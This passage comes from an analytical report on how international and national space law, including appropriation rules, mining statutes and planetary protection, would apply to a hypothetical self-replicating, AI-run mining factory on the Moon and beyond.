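Each machine in the factory case could behave properly, landing, digging and building a copy without claiming anything. The difficulty is the combined effect of the copies, because good sites are few. Water ice, for example, is concentrated near the lunar poles. As an illustration with invented areas, suppose that each 100-tonne factory needs one hectare, the number of factories doubles every year, and the best sites on the Moon cover 100 square kilometres in total.

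| Year | Factories | Area needed (km²) | Share of the best sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 10% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 41 | 41% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 82 | 82% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 164 | All of them |

In year fourteen the system would have taken every good site while covering less than a thousandth of one percent of the lunar surface. A government that became worried when the factories had taken a tenth of those sites would have little more than three years to act before the rest were gone.

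Whether this breaches Article II depends on what appropriation means. On a permissive reading, which fits the Accords, appropriation requires somebody to treat the ground as their own, for instance by refusing others entry, selling title or holding a site after work there has stopped. On that reading, the company could fill all 100 square kilometres as long as each factory was really operating, because the treaty gives latecomers no better right than the first arrival.

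Older law on territory supports this view. States could once acquire ownerless land on Earth by occupying it, but only if they had actual control and intended to act as sovereign, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in its 1933 judgment on Eastern Greenland. If "occupation" in Article II has that meaning, machines that choose sites by ice content do not legally occupy the Moon when no government claims sovereignty. However, the phrase "by any other means" suggests that the drafters meant to prohibit more than formal occupation.

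On the critics' strict reading, the first commercial extraction already breaches Article II, so the date of occupation hardly matters. Replication makes the breach worse, because each copy consists largely of lunar material that the company has turned into its own equipment. This rule is clear, but many governments have already rejected it.

On a middle reading, lawful use could become appropriation once it gives one state lasting and exclusive control of an area, because Article II treats use and occupation as ways of appropriating. Article I supports this reading, since equal freedom of use would do little for a state that finds every workable site full. In the example, State A's use would become appropriation at some point between years ten and fourteen, although no single landing was unlawful. If State A is responsible for all the copies, it could not avoid this conclusion by considering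 each one separately. The conclusion would also hold even if nobody intended the outcome.

The middle reading fits the treaty's wording best. It explains why the drafters included "use", and it does not make every excavation illegal. Its weakness is that the treaty gives no percentage at which use becomes appropriation, so a tribunal would have to invent one. Three states that each held a third of the sites might also exclude everyone else without any of them having appropriated the Moon. Later proposals to cap use are attempts to set the threshold that Article II lacks.

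### Do safety zones help?

The Artemis Accords provide for safety zones to keep operations apart. A safety zone is the area in which an operation, or an accident during it, could reasonably cause harmful interference with others. The state in charge announces the zone, and other signatories commit to giving notice and coordinating before they operate inside it. The zone's size should reflect the work and follow accepted engineering principles, and the zone should end when the work ends. Signatories commit to respecting free access, so a zone does not entitle anyone to keep others out.

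For an ordinary mine, this makes it easier to tell use from occupation. Other signatories can ask for the basis of a zone and judge whether the operator is holding more ground than it needs. Turning away a visitor who had given notice and coordinated properly would be good evidence of occupation.

A self-replicating system fits the scheme badly because safety zones are temporary only if operations end, and the factory is meant to keep operating. Zones can also be much larger than the equipment inside them. If each factory's zone had a radius of one kilometre, it would cover about three square kilometres. By year five, the zones of 32 factories would have a combined area of about 100 square kilometres, equal to all the best sites, while the factories themselves would occupy a third of one square kilometre. Overlapping zones would cover the sites more slowly, but safety zones could still close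 off the good sites years before the machines filled them.

Governments also apply the Accords only to their civil space agencies and entities acting on their behalf, so a company mining for its own profit is outside them unless State A writes similar terms into its licence. The Accords cover the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, with some surrounding orbits and routes, and *The Artemis Accords and International Space Law* notes that other bodies fall outside their scope. The Outer Space Treaty covers celestial bodies at any distance, so it alone would still apply if a copy reached a moon of Jupiter or another star.

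### What could another state demand?

Article IX requires states to act in space with due regard to the corresponding interests of the other parties. The law of the sea uses the same phrase and offers some guidance on its meaning. In a 2015 arbitration between Mauritius and Britain over the Chagos Islands, the tribunal held that how much regard a state owes depends on the importance of the other side's rights, the expected damage, the importance of the planned activity and the alternatives. The phrase doesn't ban all harm, but a state must do more than note the other side's rights, and usually this involves at least some consultation. If a court applied this approach to the Moon, State A would have to find out who else worked near the factory, estimate the effects on them and consider whether the machines could dig elsewhere.

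Article IX also requires a state to consult before proceeding with an activity planned "by it or its nationals" if it has reason to believe the activity would cause potentially harmful interference with other parties' peaceful activities in space. Because this duty covers nationals, it applies to the company's plans however one reads "national activities" in Article VI. A state that fears interference from someone else's plans may also request consultation.

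Suppose State D runs seismometers a few kilometres from the factory, and vibration from the digging would ruin their readings. State D could demand that State A consult it before digging starts. Under Article XI it could ask for information about the nature, conduct and location of the work, which State A has agreed to give as far as is "feasible and practicable". Under Article XII its representatives could visit the factory after reasonable notice, if State D opened its own installations in return. If State A ignored all these requests, State D could claim a breach of due regard and call on State A to stop and repair the harm.

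It could not veto the project. Article IX does not oblige the two states to agree, sets no deadline and does not expressly require a state to accept a request for consultation. A country with no lunar programme would be in a weaker position, because the duty to consult protects "activities", and hoping to mine the Moon in thirty years is not yet an activity. It would have to rely on the duty of due regard, arguing that its interest in having somewhere left to go corresponds to State A's interest in expanding. That argument is credible but untested.

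The duty to consult concerns planned activity, but if software chooses the sites, people may plan nothing in detail after the first landing. Consultation limited to that landing would cover one hectare. The better view is that the plan includes the growth the designers intend, so State A should consult on the whole expansion before launch and again whenever the expected course changes. Article IX's duty to avoid harmful contamination, which is the basis for planetary protection, also applies from the start.

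### Weapons in orbit and on the Moon

Article IV bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. The Moon and other celestial bodies must be used "exclusively for peaceful purposes", and military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests are banned there. Military personnel may still take part in science and other peaceful work.

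The United States relied on this gap, at least implicitly, in September 2026, when Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told a conference that the Space Force has "on-orbit space control weapons". American officials had never before acknowledged putting a weapon in orbit, according to a magazine report cited in Meduza's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed a space* (2026). Meink did not explain what the weapons were, how they worked or what they would target, according to the Associated Press' *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026). The AP report describes space as a frontier that treaties reserve for peaceful purposes, but Article IV applies that rule to celestial bodies, not to orbit.

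The space lawyer Alexander Simmonds, in *Space weapon deployment could signal ‘watering down’ of law*, writes that placing a weapon in space is not inherently unlawful. He thinks the weapon he discusses is probably meant for attacking satellites. In his view, Article III matters more than Article IV because it brings in the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict, and due regard requires any attack to be proportionate and to spare states that are not involved. These rules restrict how a state uses a weapon but don't stop it from deploying one, so a state can openly place weapons in orbit as long as they are not weapons of mass destruction.

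Article IV's limits on the factory depend largely on where the activity happens. On the Moon or an asteroid, State A could not use the factory as a military base or let it test weapons. If the factory built satellites that a military customer later armed in orbit, Article IV would prohibit them only if they carried weapons of mass destruction. A plant on the Moon dedicated to making weapons would be much harder to defend legally, although lawyers disagree about whether the treaty's word "peaceful" excludes everything military or only aggression.

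The electromagnetic launcher in SpaceX's lunar plans would send satellites off the Moon but could, with changes, throw rocks at the Earth. Article IV does not ban equipment just because it could be used as a weapon, and it expressly allows equipment that peaceful exploration needs. A 1948 UN definition of weapons of mass destruction includes future weapons with destructive effects comparable to those of atomic, chemical or biological arms. A launcher built for large-scale bombardment might meet that definition, while one that ships satellites would not. Other states would have to judge a launcher's purpose from its design, its software and what their inspectors saw.

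### What the Moon Agreement would add

The Moon Agreement would regulate the factory much more closely. It covers the Moon and the other celestial bodies in the solar system, and calls them and their resources "the common heritage of mankind". Its parties must set up an international regime to govern mining when mining "is about to become feasible". The regime would manage resources and share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and those that contributed to exploration. The parties have never set it up. The agreement does not expressly ban mining in the meantime, and it requires resource activities to be compatible with the regime's purposes, which suggests that some may go ahead.

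Several of the Moon Agreement's rules would give State D more than the Outer Space Treaty does. A party must not interfere with the activities of other parties on the Moon. A party asked to consult must do so without delay, and any other party may join. The right to inspect does not depend on reciprocity. For a mission lasting more than 60 days, the state must report on the mission's conduct every 30 days, and after six months it need report only significant additions.

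A state may also use only the area that a station requires, must tell the UN Secretary-General where the station is and must not impede free access. These rules would restrain a single factory that fenced off a valley, but they would do less against replication, since a thousand factories require a thousand times the area and the agreement does not limit their number. Any real limit would have to come from the regime, which has not been established.

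The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists no signature by the United States, Russia, China or Japan. France and India signed but did not ratify. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Colombia as a party, but the UN list does not. The countries best able to mine had the most to lose from promising to share. The L5 Society, which campaigned for space settlement, lobbied the US Senate against the agreement.

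Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords in July 2022, gave notice of withdrawal from the Moon Agreement in January 2023 and ceased to be a party a year later. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* notes that it was the first state to withdraw from any of the five UN space treaties. Finnigan (2023), writing for the non-profit For All Moonkind, suggests that the agreement's strict rules on resources may explain the decision. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, finds it unsurprising, given the country's plans for its space sector and its place in the Accords. Both explanations are inferences, and belonging to the Accords does not require withdrawal. Australia was among the first to sign them and is still a party to the Moon Agreement.

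The Moon Agreement could still apply to the factory because of its launch site. Kazakhstan is a party and leases the Baikonur launch site to Russia. If State B were Kazakhstan, it would have to apply the agreement to its own national activities on the Moon. On the majority reading of Article VI, though, the mining would normally be State A's activity, and the agreement would not bind State A unless it had also joined.

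## Do national space-mining laws limit what machines may extract?

The Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how much anyone may mine. Several governments that want to attract mining companies have passed laws that settle the narrower question of who owns the material once it is mined. The United States was first, in 2015, followed by Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. Pavlova and Klyuchnikova, in *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities*, conclude that all four laws in effect secure ownership for the countries' own companies. Brazil's 2024 space act is a general law on space activities, not a mining statute.

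### What each law grants and requires

Under the U.S. Code's *Asteroid resource and space resource rights*, a US citizen engaged in "commercial recovery" may possess, own, transport, use and sell the material it obtains "in accordance with applicable law, including the international obligations of the United States". "Citizen" includes American companies and foreign companies that Americans control. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization* (2023) cover non-living resources "in situ" (in their original place), such as water and minerals. The statute creates no mining licence and no reporting duty for companies. Congress evidently knew that Article VI required more, because it also told the President to report within 180 days on the powers the government would need for authorization and continuing supervision.

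Luxembourg took a stricter approach. The Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017) opens by declaring that space resources "are capable of being owned", then forbids anyone to explore or use them without written authorization for the mission. Ogier's *The Luxembourg Space Law* (2017) lists the four types of company that qualify. An applicant must submit a mission programme and a risk assessment, and show that it can cover the risks financially. The responsible ministers may attach limits to the mission and must supervise it. They must withdraw the authorization if the company no longer meets the conditions. The law also contains criminal penalties, according to Chambers' *Luxembourg law on the exploration and use of space resources* (2017).

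The UAE's 2019 federal law left the terms for mining permits to the Cabinet, which issued them in *Cabinet Resolution No. (19) of 2023 Concerning the Space Resources Regulations* (2023). The UAE then replaced its framework for regulating the space sector with a newer decree-law, and the Cabinet's rules under it allow authorizations to be transferred, suspended or revoked.

Japan's 2021 act ties ownership most closely to a plan. An operator applying to control a spacecraft from Japan must describe the purpose, period, place and method of its mining. If the government approves the plan, the operator owns whatever it extracts under that plan once it takes possession with the intention of owning it. The government publishes the main details unless doing so would unfairly harm the operator. In 2022, ispace became the first company to obtain such a permit, which allowed it to collect lunar soil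 and sell it to NASA, but its lander crashed in April 2023 before it could collect any.

| Law | Who may hold the right | Permission needed to mine | Conditions and reports | Limit on quantity, area or duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2015) | US citizens, including companies that Americans control | None under this statute | Compliance with applicable law and treaties; no company reports | None |
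| Luxembourg (2017) | Certain types of Luxembourg-based company | Written authorization for each mission | Risk assessment, financial cover, audited accounts, continuing supervision | None in the statute; ministers may add limits |
| UAE (2019 and later) | Operators that the space agency authorizes | Authorization from the space agency | Terms in Cabinet rules and the authorization | Left by the 2019 law to the Cabinet |
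| Japan (2021) | Operators with an approved plan | Permit covering a mining plan | Respect for treaties and other states' interests; government publishes plan details | None in the statute; the plan states place and period |

The American, Luxembourg and Japanese statutes therefore set no maximum tonnage, area or number of machines. Officials in Luxembourg and Japan could still limit a particular project, and for a factory that copies itself, a time limit also limits quantity. Suppose Japan approved a ten-year plan for the factory case. If the number of factories doubled every year, the company would finish with 1,024. A three-year extension would bring the total to 8,192, which covered 82 percent of the Moon's best sites in the earlier illustration. An official used to ordinary mines might easily treat three more years as a modest change.

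### Ownership when the product is another machine

The American right applies to a company engaged in "commercial recovery", a phrase the act leaves undefined. The Space Review finds the omission notable because Congress had defined the phrase in another law. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 defines it as recovery at a substantial rate with the aim of selling minerals or using them commercially for profit, even if no profit follows. If a court borrowed that meaning, the factory would probably qualify even in years when it sold nothing, since the company copies machines to make goods later. A system whose only purpose was to spread would have a much weaker claim.

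The statute gives the company the right to "use" what it obtains, and on any ordinary reading, making a machine from lunar metal would count as using the metal. The statute does not require the company to sell the material or bring it to Earth. A system with 96 percent closure that began with one 100-tonne factory would contain about 98,000 tonnes of lunar material by year ten, all of it in machines.

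The company would normally own the copies too, without any need for a special rule in the statutes, because a company that makes something from its own material with its own equipment generally owns the result. The AI cannot own anything under the American act, since software is neither an individual citizen nor a company. The company's ownership does not determine whether State A also has jurisdiction over a copy.

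The software could complicate the company's title. The company may own all the metal in a copy while the developer in State C still owns the rights to the AI that runs it. If the contract allows one installation, the company would need further permission to put the AI into 1,024 factories. None of the mining statutes limits numbers in this way, but the contractual limit depends entirely on the developer's willingness to enforce it.

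The other complication is treaty compliance, because the American act gives the company no clear right to material it takes in breach of the United States' international obligations. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, argues that the ban on appropriation does not extend to exploiting such resources, in which case the condition would rarely matter. On the middle reading of Article II, however, lawful mining could become appropriation as the factories filled the good sites. If that happened in year twelve, the company would have good title to the first 4,096 factories, but during the next year it would build another 4,096 from material it had no clear right to take. Because each doubling adds as many factories as already exist, a late breach could cast doubt on the ownership of half the system.

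A competitor or creditor would still have to persuade a court to decide the point. The Space Review notes that the act is also unclear about what people can own. Land is not alive, so it seems to fit the definition of a space resource, but private ownership of the lunar surface would be very hard to reconcile with Article II. Congress disclaimed American sovereignty over celestial bodies in the same legislation, which supports the narrower reading that the company owns the soil it removes but not the pit.

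### Permission for new sites and new generations

The American, Luxembourg and Japanese space-mining laws do not require new approval merely because a machine copies itself. The American act requires no approval at all, though other American licensing rules may apply. In Luxembourg, whether copies need new approval depends on what counts as the mission. If the company's programme describes a factory that will copy itself across one lunar region, a single authorization could cover thousands of machines. Copies sent to asteroids that the programme does not mention would be hard to fit within that authorization.

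Japan's act is clearer because it makes ownership conditional on following the approved plan. If a copy mines outside the approved place or period, the company cannot rely on the act for title to what that copy extracts. The company would need approval to change the plan, even if its AI had good engineering reasons for choosing another site. An applicant could try to avoid this by describing the place very broadly, perhaps as "the Moon and near-Earth asteroids". The rule's effect would then depend on whether officials accepted that description.

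A regulator could write better conditions for self-copying machines without changing any of these laws. For example, it could approve a fixed number of copies and require the company to apply again before the next doubling. Luxembourg's power to attach limits seems broad enough for this. The regulator would have to set these conditions at the start, because the company would have much less reason to accept new limits after the first factory had landed.

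### Choosing the easiest jurisdiction

A new space-mining company has considerable freedom to choose where to incorporate, and Luxembourg has openly competed to attract such companies. JD Supra's *Luxembourg sets out to become a global hub* describes a planned €100 million fund for space-resource companies and lists Planetary Resources, Deep Space Industries and ispace among the firms that had made agreements with the government. A founder could compare funding, tax and paperwork before choosing a country.

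An existing company would find it harder to leave its old regulator behind, because opening an office in another country can add a regulator without removing the first. An American-controlled subsidiary in Luxembourg still counts as a US citizen under the American act. Watson Farley & Williams' *Key features of the new United Arab Emirates regulations on space activities* (2023) explains that the UAE's rules cover activities in the country, its nationals, companies with headquarters there and spacecraft on its register. Luxembourg's general space statute, in the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of December 15th 2020 on space activities* (2020), applies to operators of any nationality acting from its territory.

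Luxembourg also tries to prevent companies from using fronts. Its 2017 law does not let anyone hold a mining authorization through another person or as an intermediary. In the factory case, the company in State A could not set up a Luxembourg firm to hold the authorization while it ran the mine itself. It would have to move real management to Luxembourg, which would then probably take State A's place in the example.

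A company could also choose a country with no mining statute. It would have no explicit promise that its government will recognise its title, but it might not need a mining licence. This is a bad trade for a business that sells lunar water, because its customers, lenders and insurers will want proof of ownership, but a better one for a company that turns nearly everything it digs up into more of its own machines. The conditions that mining statutes attach to ownership therefore have the least influence on the kind of mine that could grow fastest.

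### Do the laws restrain mining or promote it?

The laws of Luxembourg and Japan best support the argument that national space-mining laws limit what machines may extract. Both require officials to examine a project before it starts and operators to respect international obligations. Luxembourg's government can also withdraw permission and prosecute. Without these laws, officials might have no specific power to ask a mining company how many copies of its machines it planned to make.

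The laws nevertheless seem intended to promote space mining. The American act directs the government to facilitate and promote commercial recovery (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Luxembourg's government says it wants private operators to be confident about their rights (Luxembourg Space Agency, *Luxembourg is the first European nation to offer a legal framework*, 2017). Japan's act has "promotion" in its title. Investors also wanted these laws. *Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law, explains that space mining needs very large investments and that investors ask for legal certainty before making them.

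Judging by the texts, the American act promotes mining more than it restricts companies, because it gives them a right and adds no permit of its own. Luxembourg and Japan promote mining by regulating it. Their laws could restrain the factory substantially if officials insisted on detailed plans and firm limits, but a government that wanted the industry could approve rapid growth without breaking its own law. The treaty condition cannot add much restraint, because the states that passed these laws also believe the treaty allows mining.

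### The UN working group's draft principles

International rules could reduce the advantage of choosing a country with lenient laws. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has a working group on space resources. The group must study existing law, assess whether a further framework would help and develop recommended principles, according to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. The committee would have to agree to the principles by consensus, and the General Assembly might then adopt them.

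Its chair, Steven Freeland, and vice-chair, Ayman Ahmed, set out the points of agreement and dispute in July 2025. Their *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* would have states review private mining projects before authorizing them and supervise them continuously afterwards. States would report the nature, locations and results of the work and, as far as practicable, restore the sites when it ended. The draft would give other countries more than Article IX does. A state asked to consult would have to do so in good faith, and due regard would extend to countries that cannot yet mine but "may wish to do so in the future".

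The July 2025 draft does not mention AI, autonomous operation or self-replication. Freeland co-wrote the argument that people will need to intervene in missions run by AI agents, so the omission probably isn't due to ignorance of the issue. The draft's general duties would still apply to an AI-run mine, with one exception. The draft asks states to refrain from "intentional actions" that may cause harmful interference, so if the factory's AI unexpectedly dug through another country's instruments, State A could argue that nobody had intended it.

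The group had not reached general agreement on several ideas that matter more for self-copying machines. One would tell states to avoid depleting the resources at a site, which is closer to a limit on quantity than anything in the American, Luxembourg or Japanese statutes. Another would have states consider an international system for registering objects built in space from local material, including the factory's copies. The group had also not agreed to declare that extraction is not inherently appropriation. Space Renaissance International, which advocates human expansion into space, argues in its *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) that investors need that declaration.

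The definition of mining was also unsettled. The main text covers extracting and using resources, with processing and transport still in brackets, while one alternative expressly adds products made from those resources. The wider wording would make it harder to argue that a factory stops using space resources once it has turned the metal into a machine.

Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, reports that the group's consolidated draft appeared in September 2026, with earlier alternatives selected, combined or removed, so some of the July 2025 options may be gone. The draft is non-binding and still open to negotiation. The United Nations' *Outer Space* transcript of the April 2026 session records a plan for up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, to reach consensus by 2027. If the group succeeds, State A could make the principles binding on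 the company by writing them into its licence.

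## Would planetary protection rules stop self-replicating machines?

National mining laws don't limit how many machines a company may build. Planetary protection rules, which are meant to prevent biological contamination between Earth and other worlds, do include numerical limits, but these apply to microbes. A machine that builds metal copies of itself may carry very few microbes.

### From harmful contamination to mission categories

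Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to study and explore celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination". They must also avoid adverse changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, and adopt appropriate measures where necessary. The treaty does not define "harmful contamination".

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific organisation, has supplied most of the detail on planetary protection. It passed resolutions on it in 1964, before the treaty existed, and has revised its guidance many times since. COSPAR (2026) published the current Policy on Planetary Protection in January 2026, after its bureau approved the text on 7 November 2025. The panel that drafts the policy is made up of independent scientists and members from space agencies, including those of the United States, China, Russia, India and Europe.

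COSPAR's planetary protection policy aims to keep missions from spoiling research into the origin of life and the chemistry that led to it, and to keep returning spacecraft from endangering the Earth. The precautions depend on the destination and on whether the spacecraft lands.

| Category | Missions | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to Mercury, Jupiter's moon Io, or asteroids that heat has altered but not melted | Little or nothing |
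| II | Any mission to the Moon, Venus, comets, carbon-rich asteroids or the giant planets | Short reports; lunar landers also list certain organic materials |
| III | Flybys and orbiters at Mars and icy worlds | Cleanroom assembly; limits on the chance of an accidental crash or of contamination |
| IV | Landers on Mars and icy worlds | Limits on microbes or on the probability of contamination |
| V | Missions that return to the Earth or the Moon | Strict containment if they come from Mars or another possibly habitable body; otherwise nothing extra |

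Icy worlds are round bodies with an outer layer of mostly water ice, such as Europa, Titan and the dwarf planet Ceres. A mission to one can move down to Category II if its team shows that the spacecraft has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching anywhere warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. No known Earth organism can reproduce below that temperature.

### The limits for Mars

Engineers count bacterial spores, the dormant form in which some bacteria survive heat and dryness, on spacecraft bound for Mars. They heat a sample from the spacecraft to 80°C for 15 minutes, then count the microbes that grow in a laboratory dish. COSPAR's policy limits an ordinary lander to an average of 300 spores per square metre, 300,000 on all its surfaces, and 500,000 in total, including those inside joints and materials.

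The surface limit falls to 30 spores for a lander that looks for living organisms or enters a Special Region, where Earth organisms are likely to reproduce. The team can apply this limit to the whole lander or only to the parts that touch the samples or the region. The 30-spore figure is based on a lander that already meets the 300,000 limit and then gets a further treatment that kills all but one spore in ten thousand.

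These counts grew out of a probability limit, whose history NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, gave in a 2026 directive (reprinted in Cowing 2026, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*). In the 1960s COSPAR set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that a mission would expose another world to Earth life that could survive and multiply there. According to Isaacman, the figure simply reflected how well engineers could sterilise hardware with dry heat at the time.

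Isaacman told NASA to return to that limit immediately as a baseline, and asked for recommendations on wider changes by December 2026. Missions searching for life in target regions keep their existing requirements. A NASA expert team is also reviewing cleanliness practices that date from the Viking landers of the 1970s, as Cowing (2026) reports in *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*.

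COSPAR is moving in a similar direction. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the panel endorsed a second way for Mars missions to comply, alongside the spore counts. A team could use a model of its own mission to show that the chance of contamination over 50 years is at most 1 in 10,000. The change still needed the bureau's approval.

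A per-mission limit on contamination risk works well when there are few missions. Suppose the factory's copies reach Mars, State A treats each one as a separate mission, and each only just meets the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,024 machines contaminates Mars is about 10 percent. With 16,384 machines it is about 81 percent. If State A instead treats all 1,024 machines as one mission, each can have only about a 1 in 10 million chance of contaminating Mars. That standard is about a thousand times stricter, and COSPAR's list of definitions has no entry for "mission".

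### Who has to follow the policy?

COSPAR calls its planetary protection policy a "voluntary and non-legally binding standard", but Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty does bind states. A government that ignored the policy would not automatically breach the treaty, but it would need to explain how else it had avoided harmful contamination. COSPAR reviews missions when states ask and recommends that operators share their plans before launch. It cannot stop a launch or fine anyone. A company has to follow the policy only if a state puts it into a law, a licence or a contract.

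NASA's rules for its own missions, *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021), are mandatory for the agency's employees but do "not bind the public". They apply to contractors and grant recipients only as far as the contract or grant provides. In a joint mission, the lead partner is responsible for compliance.

NASA can also influence missions it does not run. It may provide hardware, data or deep-space communications to other public or private organisations on condition that they make "reasonable efforts" to follow measures broadly consistent with COSPAR's. This condition would apply to the company in the factory case if it used NASA's antennas to communicate with its asteroid copies, but a company with its own antennas could avoid it.

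A purely private American mission would face planetary protection rules mainly in the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) payload review before launch. The space lawyer Laura Montgomery doubts that the agency has authority to enforce them there. In Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here*, she argues that the contamination clause is addressed to governments and cannot bind companies until Congress passes a law to implement it. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* gives the FAA a larger role because the payload review covers U.S. international obligations, but it agrees that the agency cannot order a payload's owner to follow non-binding rules.

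If Montgomery is right, the United States would still answer to other countries under Article VI, but none of its agencies would have clear power to make the company comply.

### The Beresheet crash

A lunar mission in 2019 showed how much these checks depend on honesty. Beresheet, a lander from the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, launched on a SpaceX rocket under an American licence and crashed on the Moon on 11 April. It carried thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, along with human hair follicles and blood, according to Scientific American's *Tardigrades Were Already on the Moon*. Tardigrades are microscopic animals that can survive for decades frozen and dry.

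The biological samples aboard the Israeli lunar lander Beresheet belonged to the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit that had contributed a small archive of human knowledge to the mission. Its co-founder, Nova Spivack, had added them a few weeks before delivering the archive. TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload* quotes an interview in which he later said, "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing." SpaceIL did not know about the samples either.

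Montgomery obtained the FAA's review of the lander through a freedom of information request. The FAA had considered planetary protection. It noted that SpaceIL described the mission as Category II, and it planned to monitor contamination controls before launch. The review does not mention tardigrades. The Space Review explains that officials start by assuming that they will approve a payload and that its owner has described it honestly. Knowingly hiding an important fact from them can be a federal offence, but this did not deter Spivack.

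The tardigrades probably did little harm. They cannot revive without water, and COSPAR applies no technical constraints to one-way missions to the Moon. The case is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about contamination. An inspector might have found the animals by examining the archive closely. A factory's ability to copy itself could be harder to detect, because it may depend on software that the operator sends after launch.

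### The Moon and the asteroids

The factory would easily meet the rules on the Moon. If it landed away from the poles, the company would file short reports and list the propellant residues and other volatile organic materials it left behind. If it went to the poles or the permanently shadowed craters, where the ice is, the company would have to list all organic materials on board with a total mass above one kilogram. The list helps later scientists recognise material from Earth. The requirement does not limit the microbes on board, the amount of ice the factory digs up or the number of copies it makes.

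COSPAR says its policy does not protect the Moon and other celestial bodies, or their environments, "for their own sake". The factory could strip every shadowed crater of ice and still follow the policy's specific guidelines. A critic could appeal to the policy's general aim, since ancient ice may preserve a chemical record that scientists want to study, and digging destroys it. But COSPAR has not set any limit on excavation based on that aim.

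Asteroids get even less protection. COSPAR considers contamination controls unwarranted for most small bodies, with exceptions decided case by case. A sterile copy could land on a Category I asteroid and turn all of it into machines without breaking any rule in the policy. A carbon-rich asteroid would suit the factory better because it needs carbon. The company would have to file a plan and several reports to land there, but it would not have to leave any of the asteroid intact.

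This leniency is reasonable for missions that visit one asteroid at a time, because asteroids are numerous, most are poor places for life, and losing one leaves plenty to study. The reasoning would fail if self-replicating machines consumed most of the accessible asteroids of one type, because scientists would lose the record that the policy is meant to preserve. COSPAR could respond through its case-by-case exception, but a government would have to make the response binding.

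### Mars and the icy worlds

The rules would affect the factory much more if its copies went to Mars. But a well-designed factory might send out copies cleaner than the original, because smelting sterilises metal and the spores that came from Earth would be spread among more and more machines unless they could grow somewhere.

Contamination could still occur in two ways. A factory that makes 96 percent of each copy's mass would need four tonnes of parts from Earth for every 100-tonne copy, and those parts could carry fresh spores. Microbes might also multiply in warm, damp places in the factory, such as equipment that melts ice.

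Copies built on the Moon and sent to Mars would have to meet the Mars limits without the usual facilities. COSPAR recommends cleanroom assembly for every Category III and IV mission, and engineers normally measure spores by growing them for three days. The lunar factory would therefore need its own cleanroom and a robotic microbiology laboratory, or a modelling method that regulators accepted instead. The company could avoid this expense by keeping its copies away from Mars. Some of the rules could still apply to copies that flew past, because COSPAR also limits the chance that a spacecraft bound elsewhere will hit Mars by accident.

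On Mars, ice would be both the most useful resource and the most heavily protected. A copy that entered a Special Region would have to meet the 30-spore limit. A factory could also create such a region by warming the ground around it until Earth microbes could grow there. COSPAR reviews these cases one by one, which is practical for a few landers but difficult for thousands of machines that choose their own sites.

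The limits for icy worlds run for 1,000 years from the start of this century. They cover Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, so a company could not treat it like other asteroids. To land there with only Category II paperwork, the company would have to estimate where all its hardware might go during that period. Engineers can attempt this for one dead lander by studying how ice moves. For machines that keep digging and copying themselves, they would also have to predict how the software would behave.

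Return journeys could be even more difficult. COSPAR treats the Earth and the Moon as a single environment, so a shipment from Mars to the lunar factory would count as a return to Earth. The company would have to contain any unsterilised material or hardware that had touched Mars, and it could not crash-land the shipment. Shipments from some asteroids might need similar containment, depending on factors such as whether the asteroid ever held liquid water. If a state had made these rules binding, it would be very hard to legally run a network that moved parts freely between the Moon and Mars.

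The policy's categories do not cover planets around other stars, so a von Neumann probe that left the solar system would be subject only to the general wording of Article IX.

### Could machines count as contamination?

A government that wanted to stop the factory could argue that harmful contamination means more than microbes. Article IX does not mention life. COSPAR's policy covers non-biological organic chemicals, because they could mislead scientists looking for signs of life. Even Montgomery, who doubts that microbes are harmful contaminants, accepts that toxins would be.

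The argument is strongest for machines that have escaped control. COSPAR's original concern was Earth life that could survive on another world and multiply there. A runaway self-replicating machine would do the same, and could ruin a site for science faster than bacteria could. COSPAR also requires containment if a returned sample contains a "non-terrestrial replicating entity". In context, the phrase clearly means a possible living thing, though it also literally describes a self-replicating machine built on an asteroid.

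The argument that planetary protection rules cover physical alteration, such as dismantling an asteroid, is weaker. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 3)* proposes that policy should stop explorers from doing anything to "contaminate, change, or alter" a celestial body in ways that harm future missions. This is a proposal about what the rules should achieve, and its wording distinguishes contamination from alteration.

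The treaty makes a similar distinction in Article IX, which uses "harmful contamination" for celestial bodies but "adverse changes in the environment" for the Earth. The drafters could have used the broader phrase for both if they had wanted to protect the Moon from every damaging change. The contamination clause also applies to studying and exploring space, whereas Article I refers to exploration and use. State A could argue that industrial mining is use and falls outside the clause, although prospecting for a mine would still count as exploration.

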